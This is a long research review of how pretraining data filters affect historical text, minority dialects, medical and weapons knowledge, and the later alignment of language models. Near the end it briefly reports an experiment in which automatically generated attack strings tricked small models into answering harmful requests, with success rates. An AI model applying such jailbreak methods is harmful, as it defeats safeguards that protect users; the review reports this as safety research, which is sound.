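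The filters also affected mentions of people differently depending on their origin. The C4 list removed a larger share of mentions of Western people, perhaps because it mostly catches pornography, while the slur list removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial people. The slur list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", which are common in writing about history and race. The Wikipedia-based quality filter removed the largest share of mentions for post-colonial men and the smallest for post-colonial women.

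Different filters harm different groups, so a filter that avoids the faults of C4's word list may still be unfair. Replacing that list with a quality filter might save many pages in African American English, or it might remove them for being too informal. Neither the school newspaper study nor the test of named people measured which would happen.

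## Do they remove historical material?

Filters probably remove historical material, but no one seems to have measured how much. Old text has several features that filters penalize, and at least one toxicity classifier gave near-maximum scores to harmless historical passages. Several developers who work with archives have therefore built their own filters or left offensive text in.

### Why old text is vulnerable

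Historical text usually reaches a training corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into letters. OCR makes many errors on old newsprint. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, show an advertisement in which a standard OCR program turned "Storage-Rooms" into "Ste age Revs s" and "The Advertiser Office" into "I %e Advertiser Office". A quality filter could easily mistake a page like that for junk, and a language identification tool might not recognize it as English.

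Old writing can fail a filter even when the scan is perfect. Quality classifiers usually use modern reference text, and long books are especially likely to contain a word on a banned list. Some banned words used to be ordinary. The Ten Commandments in the King James Bible mention a neighbor's ass, so C4's word list would remove any page that quotes them in full. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that "bitch" was common in one set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or another animal.

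A lot of old text is offensive. Newspapers printed slurs and argued openly that some races were inferior, so not every removal counts as overblocking.

The losses compound when a corpus goes through several filters. In a hypothetical example, four filters each remove 5% of modern pages and 20% of old ones. If their decisions are unrelated, 81% of the modern pages survive but only 41% of the old ones.

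However, much historical text never reaches these filters, because archives often store it as PDF files and web crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, compared their large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text with the top 1,000 sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. If a model can answer few questions about the 1850s, filters may not be the main reason.

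### A web classifier tested on old text

The best evidence of mistakes comes from *Toxicity of the Commons*. Its researchers worked at PleIAs, a French AI developer, and were preparing public-domain books and newspapers for training. They tried an existing toxicity classifier on a sample and found that many of the highest-scoring texts weren't toxic by their own standards:

- A Bible passage about which animals to eat and how to tithe scored 0.99 out of 1.
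- A newspaper report of a man's attack on his mother also scored 0.99.
- A French description of eighteenth-century church bells and their inscriptions scored 0.97.

The classifier was trained on modern web text, so the Bible's archaic language may have caused the misclassification. The French passage was full of capital letters and garbled accents. The newspaper report is violent, but it calls the attack "dreadful" and doesn't encourage anyone to copy it.

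The researchers had another reason to avoid such classifiers. A developer who loses harmless web pages can collect more, but digitized historical text is much scarcer.

These examples come from one classifier, and the researchers chose them to illustrate problems, so they can't show how common such errors are.

There seems to be no audit of historical text in web corpora comparable to the audits of C4. The best-known studies of library filters measured the blocking of health, sex education and LGBTQ+ sites rather than historical ones.

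An audit could start with dated texts that exist both as raw scans and as careful transcriptions. Running each filter on both versions would separate losses caused by scanning errors from those caused by the language. Splitting the same books into single pages would show the effect of length. Researchers would then have to read samples of the removed text from each period to see how much was offensive.

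If scanning errors caused most of the losses, better scanning might save more text than a better toxicity classifier. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran two OCR programs on the same 1.5 million newspaper pages from 1795 to 1930. The newer one, which uses a language model, produced 11% more text, although such programs sometimes invent words.

### How ToxicCommons and Celadon work

The PleIAs researchers built their own set of labelled examples, called ToxicCommons. It contains 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. Each passage has separate scores for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and a fifth score for violence. The scores run from 0 to 3:

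- 0: the passage may mention prejudice or violence, but doesn't promote it.
- 1: it implies a prejudiced belief or hints at violence.
- 2: it states a prejudiced belief clearly, but not aggressively.
- 3: it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

By this scale, a factual report of a lynching should score 0 for violence, and an editorial calling for one should score 3.

People labelled only 15 passages. The researchers used these to choose a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and to write its instructions. The model then labelled the rest. Even the human labels didn't always follow the scale. A witness's account of a child found lying in a yard got a 1 for violence, although the annotators wrote that it was "not toxic or offensive".

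Most passages scored 0. In each category except violence, generally fewer than 5% scored above 0, and at most 3% of the passages in any collection received the top score. Violence scores were higher partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event.

Llama was too slow to label a whole corpus, so the researchers trained a smaller classifier, Celadon, to imitate it. Celadon processes each passage once and then calculates the five scores separately. It labels 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama takes 205. The researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of the labelled passages, half of which had no toxicity, and tested it on another 133,000.

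| Category | Training passages that scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

The ordinary accuracy figures overstate performance. If the test passages had the same mix of scores as the training passages, a program that always answered 0 for disability would be right 97.9% of the time. The researchers preferred the weighted figures, which account for how rare the higher scores are.

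Both columns measure agreement with Llama, not with people, so they miss any mistakes that Celadon learned from Llama.

### Warnings and rewriting

Instead of deleting everything that Celadon flags, the researchers add up its five scores and choose one of three treatments:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no category above 2 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 | Keep and add a content warning |
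| 7 or more | Rewrite |

They set these thresholds leniently because they considered overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection.

Because the scores are added up, a milder passage can lose its original wording while a more extreme one keeps it. Each category contributes at most 3, so a passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7. A passage that promotes racial hatred and calls for violence could total 6 and would keep its wording, with a warning. One with less aggressive prejudice about race, gender and religion, and a hint of violence, could total 7 and lose its wording.

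Llama writes the warnings and rewrites the passages. If it finds that Celadon was wrong, it notes the error in the warning or leaves the passage unchanged. Otherwise, it tries to remove the prejudice while keeping the style. If a passage contains only prejudice, Llama rewrites all of it to oppose that prejudice.

For a historian, rewriting an editorial could be worse than deleting it, because the rewritten version looks like a period source but expresses a view its author didn't hold.

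### How other archives handle offensive text

PleIAs used Celadon on Common Corpus, which has about 2 trillion tokens, around 886 billion of them from old books and periodicals. Langlais and colleagues write that they filtered harmful content before releasing the corpus, but they give no figure for how much text this affected.

*The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of 154 billion tokens of German, most of it historical. Its developers ran Celadon on about 385,000 paragraphs to check the corpus, not to filter it. Celadon's highest possible score is 3, but they treated the scale as running from 0 to 7 and counted anything up to 3 as non-toxic. Because no paragraph scored above 3, they concluded that there was very little toxic content. About 1% of the paragraphs, or a few thousand, scored 3 for race or origin, which is supposed to mean open promotion of hatred. Celadon may have misjudged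 some of them.

The same developers set rules about form sensibly, by calculating what was normal in their own data and removing the extremes, typically the top or bottom 5%. Old text is less likely to fail rules set this way than rules based on the modern web. Most of their sources kept 70% to 95% of their text after all the filtering.

Other developers choose filters source by source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applied a toxicity filter to a collection of US court cases, but not to the Biodiversity Heritage Library. The court collection goes back to 1658, according to Langlais and colleagues, and old cases often describe violence in detail. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) screened books from BookCorpus, a collection of modern writing, for toxic passages, but didn't screen the older books it took from Project Gutenberg.

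### Models trained only on old text

Some developers now want old text because it is old. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The training text should contain nothing about the First World War, so researchers can ask the model about later events without worrying that it was trained on the answers. They can also use it to study how language and social values changed.

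A modern model may not be a good substitute for one trained on period text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that a modern model still didn't write in period style after being shown examples of period prose. After extra training on such prose, its output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The paper tentatively concludes that a model may need to learn from period text from the start.

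Luo and colleagues drew almost 98% of their corpus from books in Harvard's library and kept only books with OCR quality scores above 92. They also removed modern additions (library stamps, web addresses and recent editorial notes), but they describe no toxicity filter.

Some modern text got in anyway. An early version of the model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, possibly because the library catalog dated every volume of a congressional journal to 1789, the year the journal began.

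A filter for scan quality could also distort the record, because cheap pamphlets and newspapers may scan worse than well-printed books. That record is already uneven. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that language models trained on historical texts represent the surviving texts, a selection shaped by who could write and what libraries preserved, rather than the minds of people in the past.

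### Should offensive historical text stay in?

If a model is supposed to represent 1913, removing the period's racism would defeat the purpose. The PleIAs researchers labelled by hand a newspaper column about Langston, a Black politician contesting a seat in Congress. The column uses a slur and predicts that he won't get the seat. It received the top score for racial bias, but it is also evidence of how the press wrote about Black politicians, and a historian would want the exact words.

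Langlais and colleagues argue for filtering on the grounds that many old texts fall short of modern ethical standards and that training on them would lead models to reproduce harmful language. A reader who finds the Langston column in an archive can see its date and the name of the newspaper, but a model might repeat its views without either. Luo and colleagues accept that their model may produce offensive text and plan to add warnings and other safeguards to future releases.

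Some historians object to how developers use archives, and keeping every offensive page wouldn't resolve that objection. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticizes talkie, a model trained on pre-1931 text, as an example of extracting knowledge from archives instead of collaborating with historians.

The case for keeping the original text is strongest for historical models. A general-purpose assistant has less need to imitate the prejudices of 1913, but it still has to answer questions about them. Keeping the text with its date and a warning seems better than deleting it, provided the model learns to connect them to the text. *Toxicity of the Commons* proposes warnings but doesn't test what a model learns from them. Common Corpus records each document's date when known, but stores it separately, so a developer would have to add it to the text before training.

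## What do these removals cost a model's capabilities?

Filtering out nearly everything on a subject can leave a model with almost no knowledge of it while hardly changing its scores on general tests. Ordinary filters remove a smaller share of any one subject, so they probably do less damage. But no one seems to have measured how a common blocklist affects a model's knowledge of sexual health, minority dialects or history.

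### Toxicity and quality filters

Researchers measure how a filter affects a model's capabilities by training otherwise matched models with and without it and comparing them. These experiments are called data-filtering ablations. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran an unusually large set of them for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). They started from two corpora: the Pile, which combines 22 sources, and a version of C4 made without the word list.

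*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares models trained on differently filtered versions of C4. The researchers scored every page for toxicity with Google's Perspective API and removed the pages that scored above one of five thresholds. They also trained one model on C4 with the word list applied, and another on C4 without its *least* toxic pages. They then gave each model extra training for question answering and toxic text detection, and tested it on those tasks. Without that extra training, they measured how often each model wrote toxic text itself. The table shows how each result changed relative to a model trained on the unfiltered pages.

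| Pages removed | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −24% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52% |
| Any match on the C4 word list | 79% | not reported | −1.8% | −26% |
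| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +16% |

Stricter filtering made the models write much less toxic text, at a small but growing cost in the other two abilities. The word list looks like a poor bargain. It removed 21% of the text to get about the same reduction in toxic output as the classifier got by removing 14%. (The comparison favors the classifier a little, because the Perspective API also judged the output.)

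Most of the losses are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. Longpre and colleagues could afford to train each model only once. Their two published sets of toxicity-detection scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points, even though the training text was the same. The steady decline in question-answering performance across five filtering thresholds is more convincing than any single figure.

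Some of that decline may come from having less text. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter removed more text and improved the results. The filter used the classifier from Google's PaLM model, which gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% on average, and removing 54% still improved it by 0.7%.

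A toxicity filter probably removes some good writing along with the abuse. In C4, pages with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and tended to have higher quality scores than other pages. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but also some of the best-rated prose.

The quality filter also had uneven effects. It improved answers to biomedical questions at every threshold, but made answers to questions about books between 2.2% and 6.7% worse. The books result comes from a single set of questions, so it may not apply to books in general. It is still odd, because the filter treats books as a model of good text, and it suggests that developers can't predict from a filter's design which subjects a model will get worse at.

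### Text by and about marginalized groups

An average over many questions can hide a loss that falls on one group of people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) looked for such a loss by measuring how well filtered models predict different kinds of text.

The usual measure is loss, and a lower loss is better. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over the whole text. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 10.

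Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the standard C4, which Google had already filtered with the word list. They trained three more on versions that also excluded pages with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Those versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages, respectively.

The strictest filter clearly hurt the model's capabilities. A model trained on the remaining data predicted text about as well as one with less than a third as many parameters trained on unfiltered data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 0.17 on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on the pages most likely to be toxic. Human raters still found the model's writing nearly as grammatical and comprehensible as without the filter, so a developer who only read samples of its output could have missed the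 problem.

The filters also affected groups unequally:

- The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well (a loss of 3.412 and 3.414). Filtering raised the loss more for women.
- The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). Filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans.
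- The unfiltered model already did worse on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

The result for actors is especially informative because there was no gap before filtering. It is less clear how much these results would matter to a user, because a threshold of 0.05 is far stricter than most developers would choose and the dialect test uses the same 2013 tweets as much of the research described earlier.

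Loss can also understate a bias. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter that checks a model's *output* and makes the model try again when a draft looks toxic. If the filter always accepts at least a fraction ε of drafts, it can raise the average loss per token on a document of *n* tokens by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. For a 500-token document and a filter that accepts 1% of drafts, that limit is about 0.009, a rise too small to notice even if the filter rejected every draft that mentioned a woman. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap in loss as good evidence of bias, but they don't conclude from a small gap that a filter is fair.

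Developers often cite this work alongside *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which reached a similar conclusion with different methods. None of its four methods filters the pretraining corpus. Three change or select what a finished model writes. The fourth, which is the closest to a training-data filter, gives the model a short period of extra training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic.

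Xu and colleagues tried that extra training on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity on harmless White-aligned tweets rose 2.5-fold, from 62 to 156. It rose 2.8-fold on versions of the tweets in African American English, and 3.3-fold on harmless tweets containing words like "gay" or "Muslim". Much of the general increase probably comes from training on website comments and testing on tweets. The extra increase for the last group fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that the comments had biased labels. But the model had already learned from unfiltered text, so this is only indirect evidence about pretraining filters.

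### Removing medicine on purpose

The clearest evidence of what a model can lose comes from an experiment that deliberately removed a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping closely related subjects such as biology.

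Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology, infectious disease and neurology. It left out pregnancy, childcare, mental illness, public health and everyday references to the body. So a page about treating herpes would probably count as medical, but a page about caring for a newborn would not.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. They compared an unfiltered version with three kinds of filtering:

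- **Document filtering** removed every page that a classifier judged to be medical.
- **Token masking** kept the whole page, but the model was not rewarded or corrected for its predictions of the medical tokens. It could still read them as context for the rest.
- **Token removal** replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

To filter tokens, the researchers first needed text in which each token was labeled. They ran sample documents through Google's Gemma 2 model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not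 just "catheter". They trained a classifier that needs much less compute on these labels and used it to filter the full corpus.

Rathi and Radford's measurements show why removing whole pages is wasteful. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. It also missed many medical tokens, which were scattered so widely that only about 23% of pages had none. When the researchers varied the thresholds, filtering tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering pages did, for the same loss of ability in medicine.

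The problem is that a page is a coarse unit for removing a subject, not that the classifier was poor. The document classifier matched its labels more often than the token classifier matched its own.

### What does a 7,000-fold slowdown mean?

Rathi and Radford's most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". This doesn't mean that the filtered model runs more slowly or knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine.

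The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by the estimated compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. If a filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would do equally well on medical text after about 230 hours with document filtering as the comparison, and within one hour with token removal.

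These ratios are so large partly because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. Researchers usually describe the relationship as a power law, in which loss is proportional to *C*^−α, where *C* is the amount of computing. If α were 0.05 (a figure chosen for illustration), a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 56% higher. Those increases are still serious, but they sound less like total ignorance than the slowdown figures do.

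The exact figure of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain. Rathi and Radford say their models span a roughly 100-fold range in computing, so a 7,000-fold ratio seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. The direction of the results is clearer, since token filtering had a bigger effect than document filtering at every size, and both had a bigger effect on larger models.

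### Exams and health questions

Loss on medical articles is a slightly unfair test of token filtering, because the filter directly prevents the model from training on those predictions. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on answering questions.

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one modeled on the US licensing exam. On MMLU, a broader test, they did worse on the medical subjects but no worse on the humanities or on sciences other than biology. Models whose filter worked on tokens did slightly worse on biology, probably because some biology text is hard to separate from medical text.

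The researchers also asked the models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less likely to be relevant or coherent, but the caption to the chart of the same results gives these figures as up to 20 times and 3 times. The larger figure for correctness may describe only the worse of the two token filters. The paper therefore supports no estimate more precise than a 10-fold to 20-fold drop in correctness.

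The judge was also lenient, since it could mark an answer correct if its statements were true but didn't answer the question.

Some of the answers show gaps in the filtered models' medical knowledge. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with bacteria, while the model with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model with removed tokens recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model with filtered documents explained that a cold occurs below 40°F.

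The models wrote these answers in confident, mostly fluent English, with no hint that anything was missing. Developers could train a model to decline such questions. Rathi and Radford found that token removal made this training easier, which is an effect on alignment.

On ordinary requests with no medical content, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, with at most a very slight drop in a single run.

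The lost knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. Rathi and Radford continued training their largest models on medical articles until they caught up with the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used a technique called RMU to make an unfiltered model "unlearn" medicine after training. The model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as the unlearned model. A developer who discovers an accidental gap could therefore fill it with further training, but might need a lot of text.

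### Why deliberate removal is an upper limit

Rathi and Radford tried to remove all medical content. A filter that drops a clinic's page because of one word removes medical content only by accident, and it keeps most other medical pages. For similar models and the same subject, accidental removal should therefore harm capabilities less than deliberate removal.

Several of their own results support this, because the effect shrank quickly when the removal was less complete. Document filtering, which left scattered medical tokens in the corpus, produced a 30-fold slowdown instead of a 7,000-fold one. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training made the effect about 10 times weaker.

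By the estimate in an earlier section, C4 may have lost about half of its harmless pages about sex. A model trained on half as many pages about a subject might know it about as well as a model trained on the full set for half as long, which would be a roughly twofold slowdown. The real figure could be higher or lower, since pages vary in how much a model learns from them, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 7,000.

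The upper limit doesn't cover every case, though. A word list can remove a narrow subject almost completely if writers can hardly discuss it without a banned word. T5's lack of a token for "sex" is an extreme example. The remaining pages may also be a biased sample. If a filter keeps formal medical articles and drops frank advice written for teenagers, a model might explain the biology of contraception correctly and still answer a teenager's question about it badly.

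The experiment also provides no direct evidence about the subjects that Rathi and Radford excluded from their definition of medicine, including pregnancy and childcare. These matter here because infant care was among the subjects that the C4 word list removed. The results for medicine, a very large subject with many related ones, may also not apply to dialect, which isn't a subject. Someone would have to test separately whether a model that has seen little African American English can work it out from other kinds of English.

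### Filters for weapons and hacking

Other developers have removed dangerous knowledge from training data and found little loss in other capabilities. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, they replaced the removed text with other pages from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of documents. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the content of the text rather than the amount.

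At the chosen threshold, the model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Results in mathematics were noisier, and some thresholds appeared to help while others appeared to hurt.

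This is good evidence that a developer can remove a small, well-defined subject with little loss of other capabilities, but weaker evidence about how much the model could have lost. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it already knew little about the subject, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin. When Chen and colleagues compared filters, they found that overly aggressive ones mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. That matches the slight loss in biology when Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and it suggests that pages closest to the target subject are most at risk.

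Their experiment also showed that a filter's test scores can be a poor guide to its effect. A large model following written instructions scored highest of the classifiers on their labelled examples, but when they added it as a second check, the filtered model did slightly *better* on dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

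A more recent case involves a much larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing it. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

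However, it may not have been a pretraining filter. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If so, the base model had already learned whatever its pretraining data contained about hacking. The small drop would then indicate how much ability can survive when a developer removes only some of the relevant material, and only from a late stage of training.

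### Why general tests hardly notice

Removing medicine severely damaged performance, removing weapons text barely affected it, and removing toxic pages lowered it by a few percent across the board. These results are consistent with each other, given what each test covered and how complete each removal was.

General tests spread their questions over many subjects, so a severe loss in one subject barely changes the total score. Suppose 1% of a test's questions are about sexual health, and a filter lowers a model's score on those questions from 60% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the overall score falls by 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues' margin of error on their weapons questions was 0.4 points, so a drop of that size would be easy to attribute to chance. A developer could truthfully report no significant loss on a general test even though the model's score in one subject had halved.

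Partial removal does less harm because the same facts appear in many places. Longpre and colleagues tested this by training models on the Pile with one type of source missing at a time. Removing academic papers raised the model's score on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing general web pages lowered it by 5.9%. The researchers attribute this to web pages and books already covering a great deal of academic material.

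Biomedical papers were harder to replace. They made up 15% of the Pile, and without them the model did 5.8% worse on biomedical questions but only 1.2% worse on average. Specialist knowledge may appear in fewer places than the school-level science that many of the academic questions test.

A model can learn even from fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from short quotations in some of its English training pages. A modern assistant may also be able to look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a model trained on filtered documents could still use the missing information when a prompt included it.

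The toxicity filters removed more text from more subjects than the other filters did. At the strictest threshold, Longpre and colleagues discarded 39% of C4, including fiction, news and ordinary arguments. One would expect such a broad removal to cause a small loss on many kinds of question. The loss on a subject like sexual health could still be larger, but none of their question sets tested it separately.

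### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare two matched models, one trained with an ordinary blocklist and one without, on the subjects that such lists remove most. Longpre and colleagues came close by training models on C4 and the Pile with and without Google's word list, but they published only toxicity results for those models. If those models still exist, researchers could test them on subjects such as contraception.

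A new experiment could combine the best features of the earlier ones. Researchers should replace the removed pages with others, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the filtered model doesn't do worse merely because it had less text. They should train each model several times, because the expected differences are small. They should also test both written and multiple-choice answers, since a model can keep its exam scores but lose the ability to explain something in plain words.

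The tests would need to cover at least these areas:

- **Sexual health:** questions about contraception, breastfeeding and sexually transmitted infections, in the words that patients use as well as the words that doctors use.
- **Dialect:** whether the model understands and correctly answers a request in African American English, in addition to its loss on such text.
- **History:** questions about old newspapers, trials and political arguments, including sources that contain slurs.

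The models would also have to be large enough to score well above chance when trained without filtering. In early trials, Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb pages, so they switched to the educational ones. With a model that weak, the filtered and unfiltered versions would both score close to chance, and a blocklist would look harmless even if it wasn't.

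## Does removing offensive text make a model easier or harder to align?

Removing abusive text makes a freshly pretrained model less abusive, but in small experiments it also made the model harder to correct afterwards. Adding good examples usually helped more than removing bad ones. No one seems to have tested how a model's behavior changes when a filter removes harmless text that is about sex or written in a minority dialect.

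An aligned model behaves as its developers intend. In these studies, that mostly means it doesn't write abuse, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Filtering abusive text out of training data could make a model easier or harder to align. A language model learns by imitating its training text, so a model that never read abuse shouldn't produce it, but it may also be unable to recognize abuse, which would make it hard to teach the model what to avoid. Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models wrote less toxic text and were also worse at detecting it. However, the researchers measured toxic output before any post-training, and most people use post-trained models.

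### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both stages together. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step.

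They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- **Prompting** adds an instruction to be respectful.
- **Steering** changes the model's internal activity as it writes, pushing it away from a pattern linked to toxicity.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on examples of good answers.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

The researchers tested the models by having them continue 3,000 passages from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities. Google's Perspective API rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model's general ability.

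| Treatment | Toxicity: C4 only | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4. After each treatment, it was less toxic. The difference was tiny for fine-tuning and large for steering and preference training.

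The same steering setting may push one model harder than another, so a fairer comparison accounts for how much steering raised each model's loss. Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the C4 model, and it barely raised the 4chan model's loss. Strong steering raised both models' loss substantially. The 4chan model's loss rose by 0.61, an 84% increase in perplexity, so its writing was probably much less fluent.

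### Why might abuse help?

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how a model stores concepts. A model represents each concept, roughly, as a direction in its internal activity. It has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of the concepts' directions overlap. If a concept is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts. If toxicity overlapped with boxing, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity would also damage what it writes about boxing.

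They call this overlap entanglement. For a concept *i*, it is the largest overlap between that concept's direction and any other:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a direction with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, which makes some overlap unavoidable. When four of the patterns were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of these four, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others.

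For the larger models, they used a less direct test. For each attention head, a small component that helps the model relate words to each other, they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless text using the head's activity. When 4chan text made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. But more of the classifiers were very accurate, which matters because steering uses only the 30 best heads. This fits the explanation, though it doesn't rule out others.

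### How far does the 4chan result go?

Li and colleagues claim to give a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, but that claim is too strong for experiments on one type of small model.

4chan is also an extreme source. An ordinary filter removes a mixture of abuse, pornography and harmless pages, and putting that mixture back might have a different effect. The comparison model was trained on C4, which Google had already cleaned, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer with an unfiltered corpus would gain anything by adding more abuse.

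Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data, and the models' toxicity after steering rose again beyond that. Preference training gave its lowest ToxiGen score at 15%, but only by half a point. The researchers advise developers to find the best amount for their own models by experiment.

They also tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests by adding automatically generated strings of text. Without steering, the attack worked on at least 80% of requests for both models. Under strong steering, it worked on 38.5% of 200 requests to the 4chan model and 46% to the C4 model, though with so few requests, chance could explain the gap.

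The Perspective API's bias against African American English is another problem, because a model could lower its toxicity score partly by avoiding informal language or dialect. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened.

### Training on only the safest pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested filtering more directly. They had language models and a smaller classifier rate web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. All the models then had the same post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Finally, the researchers trained them briefly on mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals.

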